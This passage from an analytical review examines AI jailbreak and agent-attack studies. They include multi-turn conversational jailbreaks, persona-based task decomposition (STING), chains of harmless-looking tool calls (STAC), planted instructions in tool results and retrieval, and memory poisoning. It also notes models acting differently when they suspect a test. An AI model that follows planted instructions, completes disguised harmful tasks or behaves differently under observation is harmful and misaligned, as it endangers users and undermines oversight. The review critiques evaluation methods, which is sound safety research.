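The number of tries also differed. The last column of the table estimates how often at least one of five separate single messages would succeed if every request had the same odds and the tries were independent, which is the best case for retries. For both Opus models, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, this estimate is within about two points of the measured rate for conversations. The match is partly luck, since five is an assumed number of replies and real requests have unequal odds, but extra tries alone could explain the whole increase on those four models. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate is 12 and 10 points below the measured rate. The conversation itself, easier goals or more than five replies could explain the gap.

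This calculation assumes that an "attack" in the audit is a complete attempt with several replies. Conley and Chang report an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation but don't explain how the two units relate. An attack might be a full attempt using one of the strategies they tested, or it might be a single exchange within a conversation. If it is a single exchange, the published figure is the share of exchanges that succeeded, and the share of conversations with at least one success would be higher. A buyer would need to know which unit the figure uses, because 25 percent per exchange is much more worrying than 25 percent per conversation.

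The audit also leaves unclear how success was judged. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset without rechecking them. They say the mix of automated and human review behind the labels is outside the scope of their analysis, and they give no error rate for either format.

Comparing the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast avoids many of these problems, because both faced the same tests. With reasoning on, meaning that the model works through a problem before answering, the rate was 43.5 percent rather than 88.3 percent in conversations, and 24.0 percent rather than 34.2 percent on single messages. That is a drop of about half in conversations and less than a third on single messages. Reasoning may help a model notice where a conversation is heading, but this is only one pair of configurations, and the audit did not examine why they differed.

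Conley and Chang also compared five strategies for conversational attacks. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.9 percent, and Crescendo the lowest, at 20.0 percent. But in Zhang's *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo led on three of four models when every attack had the same small budget and strict judges. Different versions of Crescendo could explain the disagreement. In Cisco's results, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, since the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 points apart for every strategy.

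The audit tested models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. That is plausible, but the audit did not measure by how much. These rates would show the marketplace in the refund example how readily each model writes forbidden text, which is only loosely related to whether an agent with a system prompt and a refund tool would pay a late claim.

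Cisco and Scale AI both have a commercial interest in the results of these audits. Cisco argues that protection has to come from outside the model because no model withstood every conversational attack, and it sells a product for that purpose, AI Defense. Scale AI does red-teaming for paying customers. These interests don't make either company's numbers wrong, but they are a reason to want to see the attack goals, attack budgets and judging rules in full.

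Cisco's interpretation of the gaps also depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Cisco reports that gaps tended to be narrower at companies whose public statements emphasise safety. Opus 4.5 has a much smaller gap than Gemini 3 Pro in percentage points (9 against 55), but a larger one as a ratio, since its rate rose about fivefold, compared with about fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro.

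Conley and Chang recommend that organisations review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Under that rule, organisations would review Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest conversational rate in the audit, but not Opus 4.6, whose rate more than quadrupled.

### Developers' own tests

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two jailbreak tests, one with fixed prompts and one with conversations. OpenAI ran both without the additional safeguards that protect the model in production.

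For the fixed test, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models. OpenAI points out that the earlier models did badly for this reason, so part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage comes from how the prompts were written. To check that the new model had not merely learned to recognise the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data.

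In the conversational test, OpenAI uses automated, adaptive attackers and scores the model according to how many attempts the attacker is allowed. With n attempts allowed, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. This suggests that its resistance extends to some unfamiliar attacks.

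Subtracting Cisco's score from 100 percent does not give OpenAI's. Suppose each attack on a model has an independent 3 percent chance of success, whatever the goal. Counting individual attacks gives an ASR of 3 percent. Under OpenAI's rule with a budget of 20, the same model would score only 54 percent, because at least one attack would work in the other 46 percent of cases. A reader who didn't know the budget could mistake these for results from two very different models. Anthropic's measures differ from both. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.5, the company relied on success rates from automated campaigns of 200 attempts.

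The term "multi-turn evaluation" covers different kinds of test. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported tests that used conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests examine how the model treats a person in difficulty as a conversation develops. They cannot be used to check Cisco's figure of 24.7 percent for the same model, because Cisco's attackers were trying to obtain forbidden content.

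A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model to date. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, regressed in jailbreak resistance, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, describes the problem as partly mitigated. The regression concerns jailbreaks in general, so it does not show whether conversations or single messages became more effective.

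Anthropic also tests its Claude models with both single messages and conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests to cover new kinds of attack and found the model's overall safety performance comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. Such updates are necessary because old attacks stop being useful tests once developers have trained against them, but they also mean that a change in scores between two system cards may come from the test rather than from the model. Comparisons are most reliable between models that one company ran through the same version of a test, as Anthropic did when it found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests.

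The results for Opus 5 also differed depending on whether a test covered the model alone or the product. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. This was true for both single messages and conversations. Cisco's audit used no such instructions, so it would not measure this improvement.

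Other safeguards operate outside the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also scans some conversations in real time and looks for unsafe patterns across conversations. Only the search across conversations could detect an attacker who splits a goal across separate chats, and there would be no such pattern to detect in a test that starts every attack on a fresh account.

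Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, which are stricter in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. A filter blocks harmless requests as well as attacks, so the drop in blocks doesn't measure how many jailbreaks get through. A tester would have to attack both versions with the same budget to measure that.

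Both versions also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, even a well-matched jailbreak experiment will underestimate the risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute used a version without the guardrails against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public version. The result indicates how much an attacker could gain by getting past those guardrails, but not how many messages or attempts that would take.

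## Malicious users and tool-using agents in simulated tests

Audits of chat models measure what a model will write, but an agent can also do harm through the tools it calls. Developers have taught models to refuse by using mostly examples of written requests and written refusals, so a model might decline to explain how to commit a fraud in chat and still carry it out when it has a payment tool. To test this safely, researchers give agents simulated tools, programs that imitate an email account or a bank and record every call.

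### Early tests with harmful tasks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection of such tests. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and each task takes between two and eight tools to complete. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order with the right details, and gives partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent gets a low harm score if it refuses, or if it complies but does the task badly.

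Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2 percent, GPT-4o 48.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.5 percent. An adapted version of a single-message jailbreak that had worked on chatbots raised GPT-4o's score to 72.7 percent and Sonnet's to 68.7 percent. The jailbroken Sonnet scored 81.9 percent on the tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak did not make it less competent.

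Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks as chat requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 50.0 percent of the agent tasks and 72.7 percent of the chat versions. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, but only by about 7 points, or three tasks each, since the percentages correspond to a set of 44 tasks. With the jailbreak, the differences were larger and less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 29.5 percent of the tasks as an agent and 72.7 percent in chat, while Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

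Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) reported a much bigger gap the same month in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. They paired 100 harmful tasks for a web browser with similar chat requests. GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the requests in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose almost as much, from 8 to 67 percent, but the other models' rates changed far less. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 percent of the browser tasks.

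The conference version of the study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), describes two attempts to explain the gap. Putting about 25,000 tokens of a web page before each chat request raised the attack success rate only for Gemini 1.5. Giving the models dummy tools without the rest of the browser software also made little difference, so neither a long context nor tools alone could explain the gap. The researchers suspect that refusal training included too few agent tasks, which is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described for chat.

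Repeated prompting may be another cause. In some logs, the model refused several times in a row and then acted, because the browser software kept prompting it for the next step. A browser task could therefore give the model several chances to comply, while a chat request gave it only one. The researchers give examples of this pattern but don't report how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

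*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists similar results for other agents. In one, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6 percent of malicious tasks that the same model refused every time in chat. In another, turning models into coding agents raised attack success by a factor of 1.6 on average.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) matched the two settings more closely in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and two tool versions, one of which added jailbreak-style pressure. They used 20 fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it omitted a required approval. The table shows the results without the added pressure. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

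| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe tool calls less often for requests it had refused in chat than for other requests. The rates differed by about a factor of two for Llama and Gemma, but only slightly for Qwen, which made an unsafe call for half of the requests it had refused. Unlike the chat versions, the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

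Command R's low rate reflects how seldom it used its tools, not good judgement. It called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama. Any test that counts unsafe calls will make such a model look safe.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier work had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was lower when the request came with tools. Lower activity also predicted unsafe calls in all five. When a safe run was compared with an unsafe one, the unsafe run had the lower activity 76 to 86 percent of the time. Restoring the activity to its level in chat eliminated 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the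 model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The lower activity therefore explains some of the failure, but restoring it does not control refusal precisely enough to make an agent use its tools safely.

An agent can also make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final message. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools that could reach sensitive records, and counted the runs in which this happened. All six models did it at least sometimes. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, it happened 219 times in at most about 4,500 attack runs.

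The model writes its final message after the tool has returned its data, so in some of these runs it may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. That is better than handing them over, but if the tool sends money, as the refund agent's does, the payment has already gone through by the time the model refuses.

Training on written refusals can sometimes reduce harmful tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained several small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, the model made fewer harmful calls and kept the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested. The same training made Granite 8B and Mistral 7B stop calling tools for harmless requests as well. The researchers trained each model only once, so repeating the training might give different results.

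### A multi-turn attacker built for agents

In AgentHarm, the user sends only one message. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) had already simulated malicious users who talk with a tool-using agent over several turns. It found that GPT-4-turbo agents were riskier in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges for two of three sets of jailbreak prompts. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built a more systematic attacker called STING and ran it on AgentHarm's tasks.

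In STING, one language model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the harmful task into phases. Another, the attacker, plays the persona and works through the phases in conversation with the target agent. After each reply, two judge models check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the current phase. The attacker uses their comments to rephrase the request or move on. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase. If it has not succeeded within ten turns, STING starts again with a new persona and plan, together called a strategy. It can try up to ten strategies, or 100 turns in all.

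The test covered 44 tasks, each in four variants, for a total of 176 prompts. The variants differed in how much detail they gave and whether they named the tools to use. The researchers scored the agents with AgentHarm's checks, which measure how much of the harmful task the tool calls completed. They also adapted X-Teaming, the conversational attack from *MT-JailBench*, and gave its targets the same tools.

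| Target model | One plain prompt | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies | X-Teaming, 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 13.8% |

With ten strategies, STING roughly doubled the harm score on Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score on Gemini 3 Flash rose by only 5 points, which could be due to chance because each Gemini score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

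### How much of STING's gain comes from extra tries

For the two main scores, Talokar and colleagues kept STING's highest score from up to ten strategies but gave the plain prompt only one try. They did not test ten separate prompts, so it is unknown how much the extra tries helped STING.

AgentHarm gives a rough idea of how much retries help an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same single-message jailbreak five times, at a temperature that made the replies vary, and kept the highest score. Retries alone added between 13 and 23 percentage points. GPT-4o's score rose from 70.7 to 83.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1 to 79.7 percent, and Mistral Large 2's from 67.4 to 90.8 percent.

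STING's gains of 5 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 10 on GPT-5.1 were smaller than that, and its gain of 16 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell within the same range. Its gains of 31 points on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 38 on Qwen3-Next are harder to attribute to retries. Because the models and the attack are different, the comparison can only suggest which gains retries don't explain.

One possible explanation is that AgentHarm's prompts state their malicious purpose openly, whereas STING hides it behind a persona and a plausible reason for each step. A single message with the same disguise might achieve some of the same gain. In Nellessen and Kachman's study of tool misuse, which trained attackers for both single-message and three-turn attacks, the single-message attacks did nearly as well.

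How much conversation helps an attacker may also depend on the technique. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on a payment agent and counted unauthorized transfers. At the middle levels of difficulty, attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Five other categories together succeeded 9 times in about 34,500 single-turn attempts and 18 times in about 32,700 multi-turn attempts. Nearly all of the increase came from forged receipts, so an average over all six categories would overstate how much conversation helps the other attacks.

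A fairer test of STING would give the single-message attacker ten disguised prompts and let it read each refusal before writing the next prompt. It would also report STING's score after the first strategy. Going from five strategies to ten added only 3 to 5 points on each model, so most of the gain comes from the first five.

### Measuring how quickly an attack succeeds

Two agents can fail equally often by the end of a test even though one fails much sooner. To measure this difference, Talokar and colleagues borrow methods from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here the event being timed is the first jailbreak, and time is counted in strategies tried.

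If S is the number of the first strategy that succeeds on a goal, the discovery curve is

D(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

This is the probability that the attacker has broken the goal by strategy s. The hazard is

h(s) = Pr(S = s | S ≥ s)

or the chance that strategy s works on a goal that every earlier strategy failed to achieve. The researchers summarise the curve by adding up its values over the whole budget:

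RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S_max)

They call this sum the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. It is "restricted" because the count stops at the budget S_max, which is ten in their main test.

Suppose a tester tries to get ten forbidden refunds from the refund agent, using up to three strategies for each. The first strategy works for two refunds, the second for four of the remaining eight, and the third for one of the last four.

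| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New successes | 2 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Hazard | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Discovery curve | 20% | 60% | 70% |

The restricted mean is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.5, out of a possible 3. It equals the average number of strategies left in the budget when the attack succeeds, counting the successful one and counting zero for goals the attacker never achieves. An agent with a discovery curve of 50, 60 and 70 percent would have a restricted mean of 1.8. Both agents eventually grant 70 percent of the refunds, but attacks on the second succeed after fewer strategies on average.

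By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the least resistant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most, followed by GPT-5.1. However, the measure counts a strategy that works on the second message the same as one that needs ten messages. Counting messages or refusals would be better if an attacker pays by the message or risks suspension after each refusal.

It also relies on STING's own definition of success, which can disagree with the harm score. When the prompts to GPT-5.1 named the tools, its harm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7 percent, but STING's success rate fell from 49.8 to 38.6 percent. The margins of error are wide, at 7 to 10 points. Still, the researchers plausibly explain such mismatches by noting that an agent sometimes completes a phase from its own knowledge. STING counts this as a success, but a program that looks for tool calls gives it little credit.

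### Chat findings that did not carry over

X-Teaming was among the stronger attacks on chat models in *MT-JailBench*. Against agents, X-Teaming with five strategies scored lower than a single plain prompt on all five models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 2.2 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for the plain prompt. This is probably because its plans are designed to elicit harmful text, while AgentHarm gives credit for completed actions.

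The comparison with STING is somewhat unfair to X-Teaming, because STING's plans came from Gemini 3 Pro and X-Teaming's from the weaker Qwen3-Next. When Talokar and colleagues replaced all of STING's models with smaller ones, STING's score against Qwen3-Next fell from 67.9 to 55.7 percent. This was still about twice X-Teaming's 27.0 percent, so the choice of planning model explains only part of the difference. X-Teaming, a chat attack, also scored lower than a plain request, so a developer who tested an agent with it alone would overestimate the agent's safety. Single-message jailbreaks from chat, however, did work on agents in both AgentHarm and the browser study.

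The effect of language changed too. Earlier studies of chat models had found them easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text. Talokar and colleagues ran STING in English and six other languages on three models. They then estimated how much each language multiplied the hazard compared with English:

h(s | language) = h₀(s) × exp(β)

h₀(s) is the hazard in English for a particular goal, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Because each goal has its own h₀, the method compares each goal in English with the same goal in another language. A ratio of 1.5 means the next strategy is about one and a half times as likely to succeed in the other language as in English, if all earlier strategies for that goal have failed.

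Attacks in Telugu worked less well than in English on Qwen3-Next, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio was 0.44 to 0.74. Attacks in Urdu worked better than in English on Gemini 3 Flash, where the interval was 1.18 to 2.08. No language clearly differed from English on GPT-5.1. Five of the 18 intervals excluded a ratio of 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. Language evidently matters on some models, but attacks were not consistently easier in languages with less training text.

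Lower competence in such languages, which could make a jailbroken agent fail at the task, does not seem to be the explanation. On harmless tasks, Qwen3-Next scored 76.2 percent in Telugu and 79.2 percent in English. Writing the attack plans in the target language instead of English also changed the harm scores by no more than about 2 points. Scoring may account for some of the contrast with chat. Nguyen and colleagues found that translation attacks look far more successful when the judge only checks for refusals, and an answer that merely avoids refusing earns no credit in a test that requires correct tool calls.

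An attacker who can switch languages still does better. Against GPT-5.1, STING succeeded on 44.3 percent of the prompts in English and 77.3 percent in at least one of the seven languages. But using seven languages also meant trying seven times as many strategies, so to show that switching languages itself helps, the researchers would have to compare this result with 70 strategies in English.

Reasoning had a mixed effect. In English, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering had a harm score of 65.2 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the version that does not. But STING's success rate was slightly higher against the reasoning version, at 87.5 percent compared with 85.2 percent. GPT-5.1's harm score in English was 34.1 percent without reasoning, 30.3 percent with medium reasoning effort and 31.5 percent with high effort.

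Talokar and colleagues conclude that too much reasoning can hurt, because medium effort also had the lowest harm score in Ukrainian and Telugu. But high effort was only 1 to 3 points worse than medium effort in each language, which is less than each score's margin of error of about 5 points. The evidence that some reasoning helps is stronger. Both effects are small compared with Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast in chat, where reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks.

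### Chains of harmless tool calls

STING's tasks are openly harmful, so an agent that recognised the plan could refuse. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) applied decomposition to tool calls instead of questions. It tested sequences of calls that look harmless individually but together cause damage, such as the loss of the only copy of a document.

The attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average across 483 cases and eight agents. By the final attempt, the agents refused in only about 1 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, so the success rate depends heavily on one model's judgments.

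On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for a single prompt with the same final goal. X-Teaming succeeded 61.5 percent of the time, again less than the single prompt. X-Teaming was also at a disadvantage in this test, because the researchers limited the agent to one tool call per message and used X-Teaming's own judge.

The 22-point advantage over a single prompt comes from a scripted conversation. The researchers wrote the earlier turns, including the agent's side, so each agent started with a record of cooperation it had not produced. An attacker who can edit the message history could do the same, but an ordinary user would have to get the agent to perform those steps. The full attack also got up to three attempts at the last step. Across the eight agents, success averaged 80.0 percent on the first attempt and 91.2 percent by the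 third, so extra tries account for some of the advantage.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less about the system. In the main test, which produced the success rates above 90 percent, the attacker could see all the data in the simulated environment. In a smaller test on GPT-4.1 with working file and browser tools, the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. Planning the chain still seemed to help. On 32 tasks, attacks with a planned chain succeeded 35.5 percent of the time (about 11 tasks), compared with 12.5 percent (4 tasks) for improvised attacks.

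## Planted instructions in tool results and memory

STING and STAC tested agents whose user was malicious. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, so the agent has no bad request from the user to refuse. It has to notice that a tool's result contains an instruction from someone with no authority to give one.

In the refund example, the seller's packing note about a different account enters the context with the rest of the order record, labeled as a tool result. The model then predicts what should come next. In its training text, people often carry out a clear instruction right after it appears, and the label is only a hint that this instruction should be an exception. If the model outputs a call to the refund tool with the seller's account number, the software runs it with the agent's full permissions, because the call looks like any other.

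AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests this by pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. It has 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs, set in simulated workplaces with tools such as email and a calendar. After each run, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. For the refund agent, the tester would check whether the buyer got the money and whether any of it went to the seller's account. Both checks are necessary because an agent could avoid paying the seller by stopping work at the first odd sentence, which would leave the buyer without a refund.

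These tests usually put the planted text where the agent will certainly read it, for example in the latest email when the user asks about the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the agent must search a large collection and reads only the closest matches. In 11 standard search collections, natural questions never retrieved ordinary planted text. When the researchers added a short fragment optimised to match an expected question, the search found the text almost every time. In one test, a single planted email got GPT-4o to leak secret access keys in more than 80 percent of trials, even though many genuine emails covered the subject the user had asked about. A large collection therefore doesn't protect an agent from an attacker who can guess what the user will ask.

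### One planted text or several

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested whether agents are more vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. Their benchmark has 28 simulated environments and 644 cases covering five types of attack. The user is the attacker in two of these types. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent to carry out a harmful task. In tool chaining, the user builds the task from harmless-looking tool calls, as in STAC.

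In the other three, the attacker controls what the agent reads. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, for example by filling product pages with reasons to prefer a brand when the user asked for the cheapest item. Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's, and memory poisoning plants false memories for later use. One language model plans each attack. Another writes the messages or planted texts and revises them based on what the agent does, and a third judges whether the attack has worked.

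| Attack | Attacker | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | 74.0% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | User | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Environment | 79.2% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Environment | 79.9% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Environment | 63.3% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

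The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall success rate of 69.9 percent, but its five rates average 60.2 percent. For every other model, the overall figure matches the average.

For task injection, Jiang and colleagues also tested a one-shot attack, AgentDojo's "important message", which plants a single instruction to put the attacker's task first. On GPT-5.1, success rose from 2.1 percent with the one-shot attack to 21.5 percent with the long one. It rose from 62.5 to 79.9 percent on GPT-4o and from 41.0 to 43.1 percent on Gemini 3. Neither attack succeeded on Claude 4.5.

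These percentages fit a set of 144 cases, so GPT-5.1 went from 3 failures to 31, while Gemini went from 59 to 62, an increase that could easily be chance. Zero failures in 144 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent. GPT-5.1 and Claude would have looked about equally safe on the one-shot test alone, and nobody could have predicted from those scores that Claude's low failure rate would hold under the longer attack and GPT-5.1's would not.

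The experiment doesn't show that length made the difference, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The one-shot text is blunt and had been public since 2024, so developers could have trained their models to ignore it. The long attack is new, and the attacker rewrites it after seeing how the agent reacts. It also hides the attacker's task better. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the planted texts first lead the agent to search the user's emails, so that sending one seems a natural next step. A single text with the same disguise and the same number of revisions might have worked nearly as well.

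Jiang and colleagues tried to compare the effects of length and adaptation by varying each separately on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. As they raised the limit on turns from zero to five, the success rate of task injection on GPT-4o rose from 0 to about 80 percent. On Qwen-3 it levelled off at about 90 percent by the third turn. Giving the attacker more optimisation steps, in which it rewrites a text to make it more effective, brought smaller and more gradual gains. The researchers conclude that the number of turns matters more than the number of optimisation steps.

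The curves support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. With zero turns there is no attack, so the curve for any attack that works must rise steeply at first. Each further turn also gives the attacker another chance to succeed and another response to learn from. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have to plan all the planted texts in advance and compare one text with several.

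The long attack also requires more of the attacker. The seller in the refund example can write one packing note, but probably can't watch the agent's reply and then change the next record it reads. A long injection is more realistic when the attacker controls a whole website or can keep sending emails.

Task injection had a 0 percent success rate against Claude, compared with 73.3 percent for tool chaining. In tool chaining, the instructions come from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey, and each step looks harmless. A model that has learned not to follow instructions in tool results is no better protected, because the attack doesn't use them. The attacker also had up to 20 turns for tool chaining but only five for task injection. Claude was still vulnerable to another attack through the environment, memory poisoning, which succeeded 38.8 percent of the time.

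### When a planted text becomes a memory

Most injections stop mattering when the conversation ends and the software discards the context. An agent with persistent memory can carry the planted text into later sessions. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first session, U is the user's request together with any document the agent reads, M is the set of existing memories, and W is the part of the system that decides what to add. In a later session, the user makes a new request U′, R selects the relevant memories, and the model G produces the reply or action y. The attacker controls only the document inside U. That document is gone by the later session, but whatever W added because of it is still in M′, the updated set of memories.

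For the attack to work, the system has to store the false memory, retrieve it later, and act on it. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately on six models. They planted false memories in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using one reusable, automatically optimised attack pattern. In some tests the model decided what to remember, and in others a separate program, the memory manager, decided. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it sends files. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent acted on the memory once it was in the context.

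| Model | Stored by the model | Stored by a manager | Used in a related task | Used in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 11% |

With GPT-5.4 and a memory manager, the system stored 61.5 percent of the false memories, retrieved 98 percent of the stored memories when a related task came up, and acted on 83 percent of those it retrieved. Multiplying these rates gives the attack an overall success rate of about 50 percent. For an unrelated task, the system retrieved 13 percent of the stored memories and acted on 14 percent of those, so the overall rate was only about 1 percent. The rate for any one stage is therefore misleading by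 itself. For instance, the paper's abstract reports that retrieved memories caused the attacker's intended actions 60 to 89 percent of the time, but that range covers only related tasks.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact success rate for the whole chain only if each rate comes from cases that passed the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues instead tested the later stages on the same set of false memories for every model, partly because Sonnet 4.6 stored too few to give a reliable estimate. If the memories that are easiest to plant are also the least likely to change an agent's actions, the product will be too high. The success rates they calculated for the whole chain ranged from 3 to 66 percent for related agent tasks, depending on the model, and from 0 to 5 percent for unrelated ones.

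A stored memory also gives the attacker repeated chances without further effort. With GPT-5.4, a memory already in the store has about a 1.8 percent chance of affecting an unrelated task (13 percent of 14 percent). If the tasks are independent, the chance that it affects at least one of 50 is about 60 percent. The real figure may be lower, because some memories will probably never come up and others will come up often. Even so, a test that tries only one later task per memory will underestimate the risk over months of use.

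Whether a model stores a planted memory depends on the product and the kind of memory, as well as on the model itself. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false preferences and beliefs when the software presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, but fewer when it presented them in the style of Anthropic's or Google's. Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored memories meant to change its actions, but when it managed its own memory, it stored 64.2 percent of those meant to change its conversation, such as an invented preference.

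Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the companies' own websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so this result shows that real products have the weakness, but not how often a new attack would work.

### A single email with no second chance

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a more limited attacker, who sends one email to someone whose personal agent reads the inbox and never sees how the agent responds. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to store a false memory from the email, avoid revealing this to the user, and act on the memory in a later session. The researchers trained a model, MemGhost, to write such emails against a simulated agent, then tested it on 56 new cases.

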